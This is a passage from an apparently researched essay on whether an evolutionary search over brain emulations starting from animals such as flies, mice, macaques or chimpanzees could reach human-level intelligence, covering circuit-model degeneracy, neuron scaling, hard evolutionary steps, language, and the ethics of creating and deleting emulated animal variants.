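Matching the rhythm also did little to narrow the synapse strengths. Among the circuits that passed, six of the seven synapses ranged over every strength tested. Even within groups of circuits whose rhythms matched a chosen example to within 10% on all 15 features, most synapses still covered the whole range. Neuroscientists use the term *degeneracy* for cases like this, where many different settings produce the same behaviour. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level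 properties?* describes a similar result for pyloric circuits found by artificial evolution. Among circuits with closely matched timing, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models can show that real lobsters have such varied parameters. Their objection has less force against the point that matters for emulation, which is that someone who has only recordings of the rhythm can't work out which parameters produced it, whatever real lobsters are like. Prinz and colleagues suggest narrowing the possibilities by requiring the circuit to keep working when neuromodulators alter its cells and synapses.

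Degeneracy makes faithful copying harder but searching easier. If only one of the 20 million circuits had worked, a blind search would have needed about ten million attempts on average. Since one in 45 worked, it would typically need a few dozen.

Real neurons may not need exact settings. Prinz and colleagues cite evidence that neurons adjust their own ion channels and synapses in response to activity. An emulation that included the rules for these adjustments could correct some of its modellers' mistakes by itself. The team left open whether rules that act on single cells are enough to keep a whole network working.

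*Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) points out that neurons with equivalent behaviour in isolation can respond very differently to the same change in their parameters. A mutation that helped one emulated mouse might therefore ruin another that passed the same tests. An evolutionary search can still work because it tests each variant, but experiments on living mice would be a poor guide to which mutations to try unless the emulation matched the mice in its parameters as well as its behaviour.

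Some parameters are also riskier to change than others. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, which studied 31 parameters of the crab's version of the circuit, notes that neural systems can tolerate some changes and be very sensitive to others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that the rhythm survives altered synapses better than altered ion channels within the cells. If the result holds beyond this small circuit, a search will have to make only small mutations to ion-channel densities, which looked like attractive targets because there are so few of them.

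### Evolving a worm's missing numbers

Evolutionary search has already succeeded with a model based on an animal's real wiring. Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, used it to model how a roundworm steers towards salt. They traced the paths from the worm's salt-sensing neurons to the motor neurons in its neck and kept only the shortest, best-connected ones, which left a circuit of ten neurons. The wiring diagram didn't show how strong the connections were, or even which ones were excitatory, so the search had to find 20 values for the circuit and the simple model body.

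Izquierdo and Beer ran the search 100 times from random starting points. Each run had a population of 60 and lasted 300 generations, or about 18,000 variants. A simulated worm's score depended on how close it stayed to the saltiest point, averaged over 50 trials. Seventeen runs failed to produce an efficient worm, and 27 produced one that scored at least 0.75 out of 1. These 27 worms did equally well when the salt was spread in a pattern they hadn't evolved in.

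The 27 circuits had widely varying parameters and didn't all work the same way. Removing one of the first pair of interneurons (neurons that connect sensory cells to motor cells) crippled most of the circuits but left some able to find the salt. Removing one of the second pair harmed them all. Removing these cells one at a time from living worms would therefore rule out some of the candidates. Izquierdo and Beer see the method's purpose as producing hypotheses for biologists to test rather than one finished model.

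They also changed the parameters of the best circuit one at a time by up to 10%, and its performance declined gradually. The fitness landscape around that solution is therefore fairly smooth, at least when only one parameter changes.

Later searches had similar success. *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk* reports 108 successful worms out of 300 for a related steering circuit. *A Neuromechanical Model of Multiple Network Rhythmic Pattern Generators for Forward Locomotion* describes a search in two stages. The first evolved small, isolated groups of neurons until they produced a rhythm. The second put them into a complete simulated body and evolved the worm to crawl, while still scoring the rhythm. Of 160 runs, 104 matched the speed and bending frequency of real worms. The first stage used a lower-level model that took little computation, and it avoided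 simulating the whole body for candidates that couldn't produce a rhythm.

These experiments are probably the closest anyone has come to the proposal, since the researchers had real wiring and no theory of how the circuit worked. But they were searching for only about 20 numbers that would produce behaviour worms already have.

### Wiring plus a task

The best evidence for the hopeful argument comes from the fruit fly. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that all neurons of a type have the same resting voltage and response speed, and that all connections from one type to another have the same strength per synapse. These assumptions left only 734 numbers to find, or about one for every 2,000 connections. This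 reduction puts the scanless proposal's statistical argument into practice.

The team used gradient descent to train the model to detect motion in film clips, without giving it any recordings of neural activity. They repeated the training 50 times, got 50 different solutions, and compared the simulated neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For 32 of the cell types, biologists know whether the cells respond more to light or to dark. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion and that the cells feeding into them do not.

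The model needed both the real wiring and training on the task. With the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, it still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but it predicted motion detection poorly. Models trained on the task with only a summary of which cell types connect also did poorly. So did a model that treated all excitatory neurons as one type and all inhibitory neurons as another, which supports Byrnes's warning that modellers can't assume the parts are all alike.

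Degeneracy appeared here too. In real flies, T4c neurons respond to upward motion. In some of the 50 models they did so, in others they responded to downward motion, and in the rest they had no preferred direction. The average task errors of these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the models that had the direction backwards did the task almost as well as the correct ones. One measurement from a living fly is enough to tell them apart, and keeping only the models with the right T4c direction also corrected the predictions for two other cell types.

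In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) trained one artificial network to reproduce the activity of another that had the same wiring but different properties in its neurons and synapses. The wiring alone was often not enough to determine how the network behaved, but wiring combined with recordings from a small subset of its neurons could be. For real brains, however, Zanichelli and colleagues think recordings alone will often leave the parameters uncertain, so modellers will need perturbation experiments too.

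Errors in predicting whether a neural connection is excitatory or inhibitory (its sign) carry through into the simulated activity, according to the review *Connectomes*. In control tests, Lappalainen and colleagues found that their models could still predict preferences for light or dark without exact synapse counts, provided the signs were correct. This suggests collecting data on signs before exact synapse counts.

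### Restoring an ability and exceeding it

In all of these experiments, the modellers were trying to reproduce something an animal already does, whether that was the lobster's rhythm, the worm's ability to find salt or the fly's detection of motion. They knew that some arrangement of the parts would work, and they could recognise success. Low-level models therefore help to obtain a working emulation, which is the first premise of the argument. If a scan of a mouse leaves thousands of parameters unknown, a search could look for values that make the emulation behave like a normal mouse.

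A search for a mouse that reasons better than any living mouse has no recorded brain activity to match, because that animal has never existed. Nobody knows whether slightly rearranging the parts of a mouse brain would produce one. A test designed to restore normal activity could even reject an improvement. Prinz and colleagues would have discarded any circuit whose rhythm lay outside the lobsters' normal range, even if it worked better than the real one.

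The fly model has this problem too, even though the team trained it on a task and not on recordings. Among the 50 models, those that did the task better also tended to have more realistic motion-detecting neurons, with a correlation of 0.60. Ability and realism probably went together because natural selection had already made flies good at seeing motion. A model that saw motion better than a fly would have to differ from the fly in some way, and the connectome doesn't show which differences would help.

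Knowing which neurons serve one ability may not help much with another. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, removed neurons from a simulator of the walking fly to find small sets that could still do a given task. They confirmed that a published circuit of 148 neurons was enough for walking, and that it failed if they removed any one of its three interneurons. When they changed only the task, the best circuits they found had 155 and 149 neurons. Most of these were inputs and outputs that the search wasn't allowed to remove. The two circuits contained 11 other neurons in total, and only three of those were in both.

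Mahdavi and colleagues mention that the 148-neuron circuit reportedly keeps the walking rhythm but no longer changes its frequency with the strength of the stimulus. A test of the rhythm alone would have missed this loss. All of these results come from a simulator, so they don't establish which neurons a living fly needs.

Some evidence suggests that a brain's wiring helps with tasks the brain never evolved to do. In *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*, artificial networks whose initial connections reflected measured wiring from the mouse cortex outperformed unconstrained networks on decision-making tasks. This supports starting the search from a mouse brain rather than from nothing, but it doesn't show how to change the wiring to get something better than a mouse.

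Lower-level models could still shorten such a search by filtering out variants that are obviously broken. Byrnes expects that random changes to an emulation nobody understands would mostly break it. Suppose, as in the first section's illustration, that one variant in 10,000 is an improvement and a full test takes a day. Suppose also that nine variants in ten have seizures or fall silent, and that a one-minute simulation of a few circuits reveals this. Screening 10,000 variants would take about a week of running time, and fully testing the remaining 1,000 would take 2.7 years, compared with 27 years for fully testing all 10,000.

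The screen would have to reject only gross failures, because one that rejected every departure from normal activity might also reject the improvement. The remaining 1,000 variants would still need testing as whole animals.

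## How far an animal's brain is from human-level intelligence

How many whole animals a search would have to test depends largely on how far its starting animal is from human-level intelligence. For a primate, the distance may be short. A commenter on Mennen's post suggested that other primates might do almost as well as people, if what sets the human brain apart is mainly extra computing power. Such an animal would need only a better memory and a faster clock. The commenter later retracted this, but it is the most attractive argument for starting from an animal. It has three premises:

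1. A human brain is an enlarged version of the brain that other primates have.
2. The enlargement is what makes people more intelligent than other primates.
3. Engineers could enlarge an emulated primate brain in the same way.

Speeding up an emulated macaque brain wouldn't be enough to reach human-level intelligence. At 1,000 times normal speed, it would have more time for each problem, but there is no reason to expect it to solve problems that a living macaque can't solve in any amount of time. The argument therefore depends on brain size, mainly the number of neurons.

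### A scaled-up primate brain

Until 2009, neuroscientists usually said that the human brain had 100 billion neurons, though nobody could cite a study that had counted them. By then, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent had developed a better method. They break up brain tissue until the nuclei of its cells float in liquid, stain the nuclei that belong to neurons, and count them in small samples. The method gave an average of 86 billion neurons in four men's brains.

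Brain mass increases with the number of neurons at different rates in different groups of mammals. According to a review in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), it increases roughly as N^1.5 in rodents, where N is the number of neurons, but roughly in proportion to N in primates. Ten times as many neurons would make a rodent's brain about 35 times heavier, but a primate's only 10 or 11 times heavier. The human brain has about the mass expected of a primate brain with as many neurons, which is why Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, calls it a linearly scaled-up primate brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain also fits every other primate scaling rule tested so far, including the ratio of neurons in the cortex (the brain's outer layer) to neurons elsewhere.

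The cortex probably matters most for intelligence. In Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark*, Herculano-Houzel says that people have 16 billion cortical neurons, gorillas and orangutans 9 billion, and chimpanzees 6 to 7 billion. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* reports about 8 billion for the chimpanzee and 1.7 billion for the macaque. A person therefore has two to three times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, and nine to ten times as many as a macaque.

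Estimates of the number of neurons in the human brain are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that a sample of four brains can only place the average for men between 73 and 99 billion. Lent's own group later counted 61 to 73 billion neurons in the brains of five elderly women. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, still defends the usual figure of around 86 billion. Even 61 billion is about twice the estimate for a chimpanzee, so the claim that people have an enlarged primate brain still holds, but the range is too wide to rule out a modest departure from the primate rule.

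Neuron counts give less support to the idea that enlargement explains intelligence. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives the elephant 251 billion neurons, nearly three times the human total. Only 5.6 billion of them are in the cortex, so the elephant is not a counterexample if cortical neurons are the ones that matter. But some counts of cortical neurons in whales also come close to the human number, though researchers dispute them. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the human cortex, each of which found that some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. In one, the range was 7.2 to 14.4 billion. If that is right, some people have about as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, and number alone can't explain the difference between the two species. Comparing counts from different laboratories is risky, but the variation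 within each study is hard to dismiss.

Researchers also disagree about whether the whole cortex grew evenly. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex (the six-layered part that forms most of the cortex) and 17% of the chimpanzee's. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* puts 7.6% of human cortical neurons there, about the same share as in comparable areas of a mouse. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the lower figure counts only the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the bridge between the hemispheres. Uneven growth wouldn't be a serious obstacle to an evolutionary search, which could vary the size of each region separately.

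### Six million years and a few genes

Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, or 300,000 generations if a generation lasts 20 years. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under ten million. Fewer than three trillion individuals would then have lived in the human line since the split. That's a small number by evolution's standards, but it's up to three million times as many as the one million variants in the earlier computing estimates.

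Biologists have identified some of the genetic changes that made the cortex larger. One gene found only in humans, ARHGAP11B, arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene, according to *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes*. When researchers made mouse embryos produce large amounts of it, the embryos' normally smooth cortex developed folds. Marmoset fetuses given the gene also had folds by day 101 of gestation, when an ordinary marmoset's cortex is still smooth.

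Humans also have three working NOTCH2NL genes. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that extra NOTCH2NL made the cells that produce neurons multiply. Removing two of the genes from human organoids (small pieces of brain tissue grown in a dish) made those cells turn into neurons too early. *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* finds that NOTCH2NLB works together with NBPF14, another human-specific gene. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* compares gorilla, chimpanzee and human organoids to trace changes in how older genes are switched on.

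All this suggests that a search through genomes could enlarge a primate's cortex with few mutations, but not that the animal would be cleverer. Nobody could test the marmosets' intelligence, because they were fetuses. Some people are born with a missing or extra copy of the region of chromosome 1 that contains NOTCH2NL. Of those with a missing copy, 72% have an unusually small head, and of those with an extra copy, 42% have an unusually large one. Doctors regard both as medical conditions, and neither is known to produce high intelligence.

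*The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* points out that human-specific genes can't explain why a chimpanzee has almost five times as many cortical neurons as a macaque, because chimpanzees don't have those genes. A search that began with a macaque brain would need to find other changes first. But primates have evidently evolved more than one way to grow a larger cortex.

### Why our own evolution is weak evidence

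Evolution got from ape to human in six million years, but that doesn't show the step was easy. Shulman and Bostrom explain that even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, every civilisation would still find that evolution had produced its ancestors, because nobody would exist on the other planets to observe the failures. This observation selection effect also weakens Clune's existence proof, since an event can be possible but extremely unlikely.

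Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. In an example that Shulman and Bostrom use, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, your existence is also evidence for tails, by 100 to 1, because tails creates 100 times as many people. This cancels the evidence from your room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

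The Self-Indication Assumption makes it nearly certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, since easy evolution would produce vastly more observers like us. This conclusion favors the proposal, but the assumption also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it, which is implausible. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also look for evidence that counts under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, and they find two kinds.

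### Clever animals that evolved separately

In convergent evolution, separate lineages arrive at the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved to use tools and communicate by sight. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. One crow, named Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, seem comparable to the great apes in several respects.

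The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence in their own ancestry, but it doesn't explain why octopuses are intelligent too. So getting from a simple nervous system to something like a crow is probably not extraordinarily hard.

This leaves open how hard the step from crow to human is. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* lists three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from the level of a crow or chimpanzee, or that step may be very hard. Or the worm-like ancestor may already have had, by great luck, a kind of nervous system that was easy to extend. Eyes show how the third could happen. They evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Bird and mammal brains also share inherited parts. A bird has no layered cortex,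 but AI Impacts notes that the most common type of neuron in the mammalian cortex is also common in the corresponding part of a bird's brain and comes from an early vertebrate.

Shulman and Bostrom worry that a clever animal could be a poor starting point because its brain's design may not scale. A chess program beats people at chess, but nobody can turn it into a general intelligence by enlarging it. An octopus might be clever in a similarly limited way. The worry applies much less to apes, because the ancestor we share with chimpanzees had a brain that scaled up to a human one, and chimpanzees haven't had long to diverge from it.

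The evidence from rodents is hard to interpret. The capybara, the largest living rodent, has a brain about as heavy as a rhesus monkey's but is apparently much less capable. This could be because it has fewer neurons, since the rule relating brain size to neuron count in rodents implies that it should have far fewer than the monkey. No rodent has evolved a brain with as many neurons as the monkey's, perhaps because it would be too bulky, a limit that does not apply to software.

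### Picking locks against the clock

The other kind of evidence is timing. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that our evolution had depended on a few hard steps, innovations so improbable that each would be expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes such a step as unlikely to occur in the time available.

Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with an example in which someone must open five locks in order, by trial and error, within an hour. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails, and you hear only about the successes. In those, the two easy locks open about as quickly as usual, but the three hard ones take around a quarter of an hour each. Even a lock that would normally take a million years would take about that long. The time left after the last lock is also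 about as long as each hard lock took.

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and should stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion. If the leftover time is about one gap long, there can't have been many hard steps. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected time of step m out of n, where t_h is the habitable period:

t_m = m × t_h / (n + 1)

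People appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, which fits a model with four hard evolutionary steps. More steps are possible but increasingly unlikely. Hanson calculated that with seven steps, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did.

From this, Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since our split from chimpanzees. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose there were four hard steps and the last was the appearance of humans. The other three could have fallen anywhere in the preceding 4.5 billion years with equal likelihood, so the chance that any of them fell in the last six million is about

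3 × 6 million / 4.5 billion = 0.4%

The same reasoning applies to other animals. Our split from mice is more recent than our split from elephants, so the chance of a second hard step since then is at most about 6 or 7%. For insects, which separated from us at least 560 million years ago, the chance is at least a third. Shulman concludes from this that there may be little warning between mouse-level or chimpanzee-level AI and human-level AI.

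Watson now thinks there were fewer steps, because some took a long time to have their full effect. For example, photosynthesis that releases oxygen took around half a billion years to transform the atmosphere. With total delays of 1.5 billion years, the best fit is two or three steps, including the appearance of humans.

### One step may be enough to stop the search

Even if at most one hard step separates an animal's brain from human-level intelligence, that step could be enormous, and the timing doesn't show how large it is. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) surveys eight published lists of proposed hard steps, all of which include *Homo sapiens*. Carter's first list had only two entries, the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Watson counts the combination of traits that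 separates us from our closest relatives as an unlikely step, because a technological species could apparently have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, but none did before us.

A step that only just qualified as hard would take nature about 5.6 billion years, or 280 million generations of apes. With a million apes in each generation, that makes 280 trillion animals. A search a million times more efficient than natural selection would still have to test 280 million animals.

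Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They think humans may look unique because the first species to reach human-level intelligence takes over its niche and prevents others from following. Human-level intelligence may have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives, including Neanderthals. They also note that other animals solve problems, use tools and pass on learned behaviour. They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and their explanation has a gap. Human dominance explains why no rival has appeared recently, but not why nothing like us appeared in the hundreds of millions of years before. The clever animals in the convergence argument raise the same difficulty, because each belongs to a lineage that became clever but stopped short of human-level intelligence.

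A better reply for the purposes of an emulation is that a step can be hard for reasons unrelated to brain design. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that other primates can't get enough energy from their food to support many more neurons, and that our ancestors overcame this limit. If food was the obstacle, a search can leave it out, just as it could leave out the smaller guts of the large-brained guppies. However, nobody knows whether food was the only obstacle.

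### Language and culture

A lone chimpanzee with as many neurons as a person might still do badly on any test of human-level intelligence, because it would have no language and nobody to learn from. Theorems, symphonies and spacecraft depend on knowledge that people built up over thousands of years. Zhu argues in *How special are human brains among animal brains?* that hunter-gatherers are therefore a fairer benchmark for the brain itself than modern people. Zhu thinks language made most of the difference, by letting individuals form thoughts of any complexity and letting each generation build on the last.

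A person raised in the same conditions would also fail a test designed for well-educated adults. The obvious remedy is to give the emulation companions and teachers. Real apes such as Washoe and Koko learned simple symbols that their species never evolved to use, and Zhu takes this as a sign that language needs little special machinery beyond a general ability to learn. Zhu also cites GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and today's models are much stronger evidence. But they learn from far more language than a child ever hears, so they don't show that a chimpanzee's way of learning would be enough.

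If language is that easy, it's odd that no other species has it. Zhu suggests that the first species to master it quickly becomes dominant. But one commenter replied that most birds lack even a little language, though having it wouldn't let them dominate the planet. The same commenter cited Kevin Laland's argument in *Darwin's Unfinished Symphony* that culture is worth little until animals copy each other accurately. If each generation passes on 80% of a skill, only 11% is left after ten generations, compared with 90% if each generation passes on 99%.

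This could make the fitness landscape hard to search. An ape that was slightly better at learning from others would gain almost nothing if its companions were poor teachers, so selection wouldn't favour the improvement. A tester could avoid the problem by providing a good teacher and scoring how much each variant learned. The tester can also copy a trained adult emulation along with everything it knows, which is impossible with a living animal. Copying only helps if the search alters something that leaves memories intact, such as the strength of a neuromodulator. If it alters the genome, every variant has to be taught from scratch.

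### New wiring and a longer childhood

A larger brain needs different wiring from a smaller one. In primates, the number of cortical neurons that send or receive fibres through the white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, grows only as N^0.841, where N is the total number of cortical neurons. A cortex with ten times as many neurons has about seven times as many of these long-distance neurons, so their share falls by around 30%. The cerebellum has to grow too, because most mammals have about four neurons there for every one in the cortex, whatever the size of the brain. Simply adding cortex to an emulated macaque, wired by the macaque's existing rules, would produce a brain unlike that of any living primate.

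This objection is easier to answer than the one about hard steps. Primates come in many sizes, and biologists can measure how their brain wiring changes from small species to large ones. Modellers can then continue the trend. This is one of the few cases in which living animals show which direction a useful change should take, although beyond the human brain the trend is only an extrapolation.

Upbringing is more of a problem, because the added neurons would contain no memories or skills and the animal would have to learn to use them, probably from infancy. Some human-specific genetic changes affect this period directly. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* mentions SRGAP2C, a gene that makes synapses mature more slowly and increases their density. Changes of this kind may be part of why people can go on learning for so long, and a search that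 varied only the number of neurons would miss them.

### Choosing an animal

The table compares four possible starting animals. The neuron counts for the fly and mouse are those given earlier, and the macaque's 6.4 billion comes from *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*. The chimpanzee's 28 billion is an estimate.

| Start | Neurons in a human brain for each one in the animal's | What it supplies | What the search must still find |
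|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | about 600,000 | Senses, movement, simple learning | Something that does the work of a cortex, then almost everything below |
| Mouse | about 1,200 | A mammal's cortex, flexible learning, memory for places | Features that only primates have, and an enormous enlargement |
| Macaque | about 13 | A primate's cortex, good vision, skilled hands | A large enlargement with new wiring, and the ability to learn language |
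| Chimpanzee | about 3 | Tool use, social learning, some use of symbols | A modest enlargement, language, and whatever else the last six million years added |

The fly is the worst starting point, even though it will probably be one of the first animals to be emulated. Its ancestors separated from ours before either had much of a brain, and in the more than 500 million years since, insects have not evolved anything as clever as an octopus.

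A mouse is much closer. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* reports that almost all the structures and cell types in a mouse's brain also occur in primates. But a mouse lacks some primate features, such as a lateral prefrontal cortex, and its number of neurons would have to double about ten times to match a human's. Evolution took less than 100 million years to get from our common ancestor with mice to us, but it acted on an enormous number of animals.

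The chimpanzee is the closest of the four to human-level intelligence and the hardest to emulate. It has a third as many neurons as a person, so it would need scanning and modelling on nearly the same scale as a human brain. A team that could emulate a chimpanzee would probably be only a few years from emulating a person, which would give them human-level intelligence without any search. They would have little reason to start from a chimpanzee unless they objected to experimenting on human minds.

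A macaque would be a compromise between starting from a mouse and starting from a human. It already has a primate's brain, and emulating it takes less than a tenth as many neurons as emulating a person. But simulating a year of its life would take about 90 times as much computing as simulating a year of a mouse's, and the search would still have to get past any hard evolutionary step between apes and people.

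## The ethical case for starting from animals rather than people

The commenter who suggested starting from another primate had a moral reason as well as a technical one. Scanning destroys the brain, and altering minds by algorithm raises obvious ethical problems, so animal testing would surely come before human testing. Written out in steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Most changes to a brain make it worse, so the search creates large numbers of damaged variants.
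2. A damaged variant of a human emulation would be a person who could suffer, who never agreed to the changes, and whom nobody could delete without doing something like killing.
3. A damaged variant of an animal emulation would have a weaker or less certain claim to protection.
4. People who run such a search should therefore begin with animals.

Different people hold different parts of this argument. Mennen accepted the first step but was writing about uploaded people altering themselves. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* recommends starting with small animals and working up to humans, so that modellers can make sure the simulated beings aren't suffering in unnatural ways. This reason for practising on animals could appeal even to someone who thought mice mattered nearly as much as people.

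The argument only compares starting the search from animals with starting it from people, so someone could accept it and still reject both. It also leaves out the option of emulating one willing person without running a search, which a team could choose if it wanted only human-level intelligence.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that this would go so smoothly. It imagines a company that has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and now builds a person, Emma, by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The average of many brains isn't a working brain, so the engineers adjust it by trial and error, and the company deletes many versions of her in the process. Emma goes through the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis, and about another million before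 she can think coherently.

Bradley and Saad are writing about AI safety, and they use Emma as an illustration, not a forecast. But her engineers vary a mind, test it and discard the failures, which closely resembles an evolutionary search. If the first human emulation would need even a small fraction of this trial and error, practising on animals could spare many people.

### Sandberg's rule for virtual animals

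*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) starts from the uncertain moral status of emulated animals. Philosophers disagree about why even living animals matter. Some think they matter in themselves because they can suffer. Others hold indirect theories, which Sandberg, quoted in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*, summarises as the view that animals don't merit moral consideration and that people's duties concerning them are really duties towards humanity.

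Sandberg leaves the dispute unsettled and proposes a principle of analogy, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*: "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original" and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, a laboratory may not do anything to an emulated mouse that it may not do to a living one. A team can follow the rule without believing that the emulation is conscious. The rule may lead to some pointless precautions, but it reduces the risk of cruelty on a large scale.

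The principle is clearest for a faithful copy, because a variant has no original to compare it with. A mutation might leave a variant feeling more pain than any mouse does, or less. A natural extension of the principle is to assume that a variant can feel at least what a mouse can, unless there is good evidence that it can't.

In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg also argues that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, then pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail involves the same cruel impulse. This may appeal to people who hold indirect theories, but it doesn't carry over well to an evolutionary search, where software creates, tests and deletes the variants, perhaps overnight, with no cruel impulse on anyone's part. Someone who cares only about the effect on human character would have little to object to.

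In a 2013 talk, Sandberg proposed giving virtual mice virtual painkillers, according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* He also wanted them to have a good quality of life, which might mean improving boring virtual surroundings. Pain relief should be easier in software than in a living animal, because a modeller could silence the simulated nerve cells that signal injury, without a drug's side effects, and switch them on again later. A tester could also reward success with food and never injure the simulated body.

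But a damaged brain can produce distress without any injury, for example through seizures or constant fear. Bradley and Saad point out that engineers could watch for brain states known to accompany pain in humans, but this becomes unreliable once the brain is far outside the normal range. They also expect that disabling an emulation's pain system from the start would impair its functioning.

Selection could even favour distress. A search that scored only maze performance might breed mice that felt hungry no matter how much they ate. The tester could subtract points for signs of distress, but this might produce mice that suffer without showing it.

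Some of the best support for starting with animals comes from Sandberg's discussion of flawed emulations. He argues that if it would be wrong to let a biological person in some condition die, it would be wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. He foresees a growing population of emulated "patients" that use up resources, have no realistic chance of a cure, and contribute nothing to the technology. If only one variant in ten were that badly damaged, a search through a million emulated people would leave 100,000 such patients. The same principle would allow a tester to switch off a damaged mouse emulation, because laboratories may humanely kill a suffering mouse and are often required to.

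### Whether the variants would feel anything

One objection is that software feels nothing, so a search through emulations harms nobody. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, from a duplicate, which has the same relevant causal processes. If feeling depends on those processes, an emulation on an ordinary computer might behave exactly like a mouse and feel nothing. *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* argues instead that emulations would clearly deserve moral consideration because the features that matter are computational. Observing an emulation can't settle the disagreement, since on either view a faithful copy would behave like the original animal.

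Doubt about whether software can feel doesn't favour animals over people, however. If it can't, damaged human variants don't suffer, and the main reason for avoiding them disappears. If it can, an emulated mouse very probably does feel, because few scientists now doubt that living mice are conscious. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of scientists and philosophers launched in April 2024, says there is strong scientific support for attributing conscious experience to mammals and birds. It also says that such experience is at least a realistic possibility in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, and that it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect these animals.

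The declaration is about living animals, so it doesn't show that an emulation would feel. But it makes it hard to argue that an emulated mouse has a *less certain* claim than an emulated person. "Less certain" describes the claims of flies and worms much better. For mice, the third step of the argument has to rest on their claim being *weaker*.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch offers a way to act without a settled theory of consciousness. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a being a sentience candidate if there is evidence of a realistic possibility that it can feel, and enough evidence to suggest what might harm it. He argues that candidates warrant precautions in proportion to the risk, and that panels of ordinary citizens should help decide what is proportionate. An emulation that reproduced the brain mechanisms behind a mouse's pain would be hard to exclude as a candidate.

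Birch is wary of judging whether language models have feelings by their behaviour, because they have learned from human writing how people express feelings. An emulated mouse's behaviour is better evidence, since nobody trained it to show distress. That evidence would become weaker if testers kept discarding the variants that showed distress.

Michael Cook, the editor of MercatorNet, argues in its article *What if software could suffer?* that if respect for a being should depend on its consciousness, software will end up with enforceable rights. He finds this absurd enough to cast doubt on the whole idea of animal rights. He also bets that suffering software will never exist. But a conclusion's strangeness is weak evidence against it. Anyone who thinks tormenting a mouse is wrong because of what it feels needs some reason why the same feelings wouldn't matter in a software copy, if the copy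 had them.

### A million mice

Each mouse may matter much less than a person, but the search would create a great many of them. A million variants tested for a year each would live a million years in total. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Shulman and Bostrom, lists the ease of exact copying among the reasons digital minds could have extreme moral claims.

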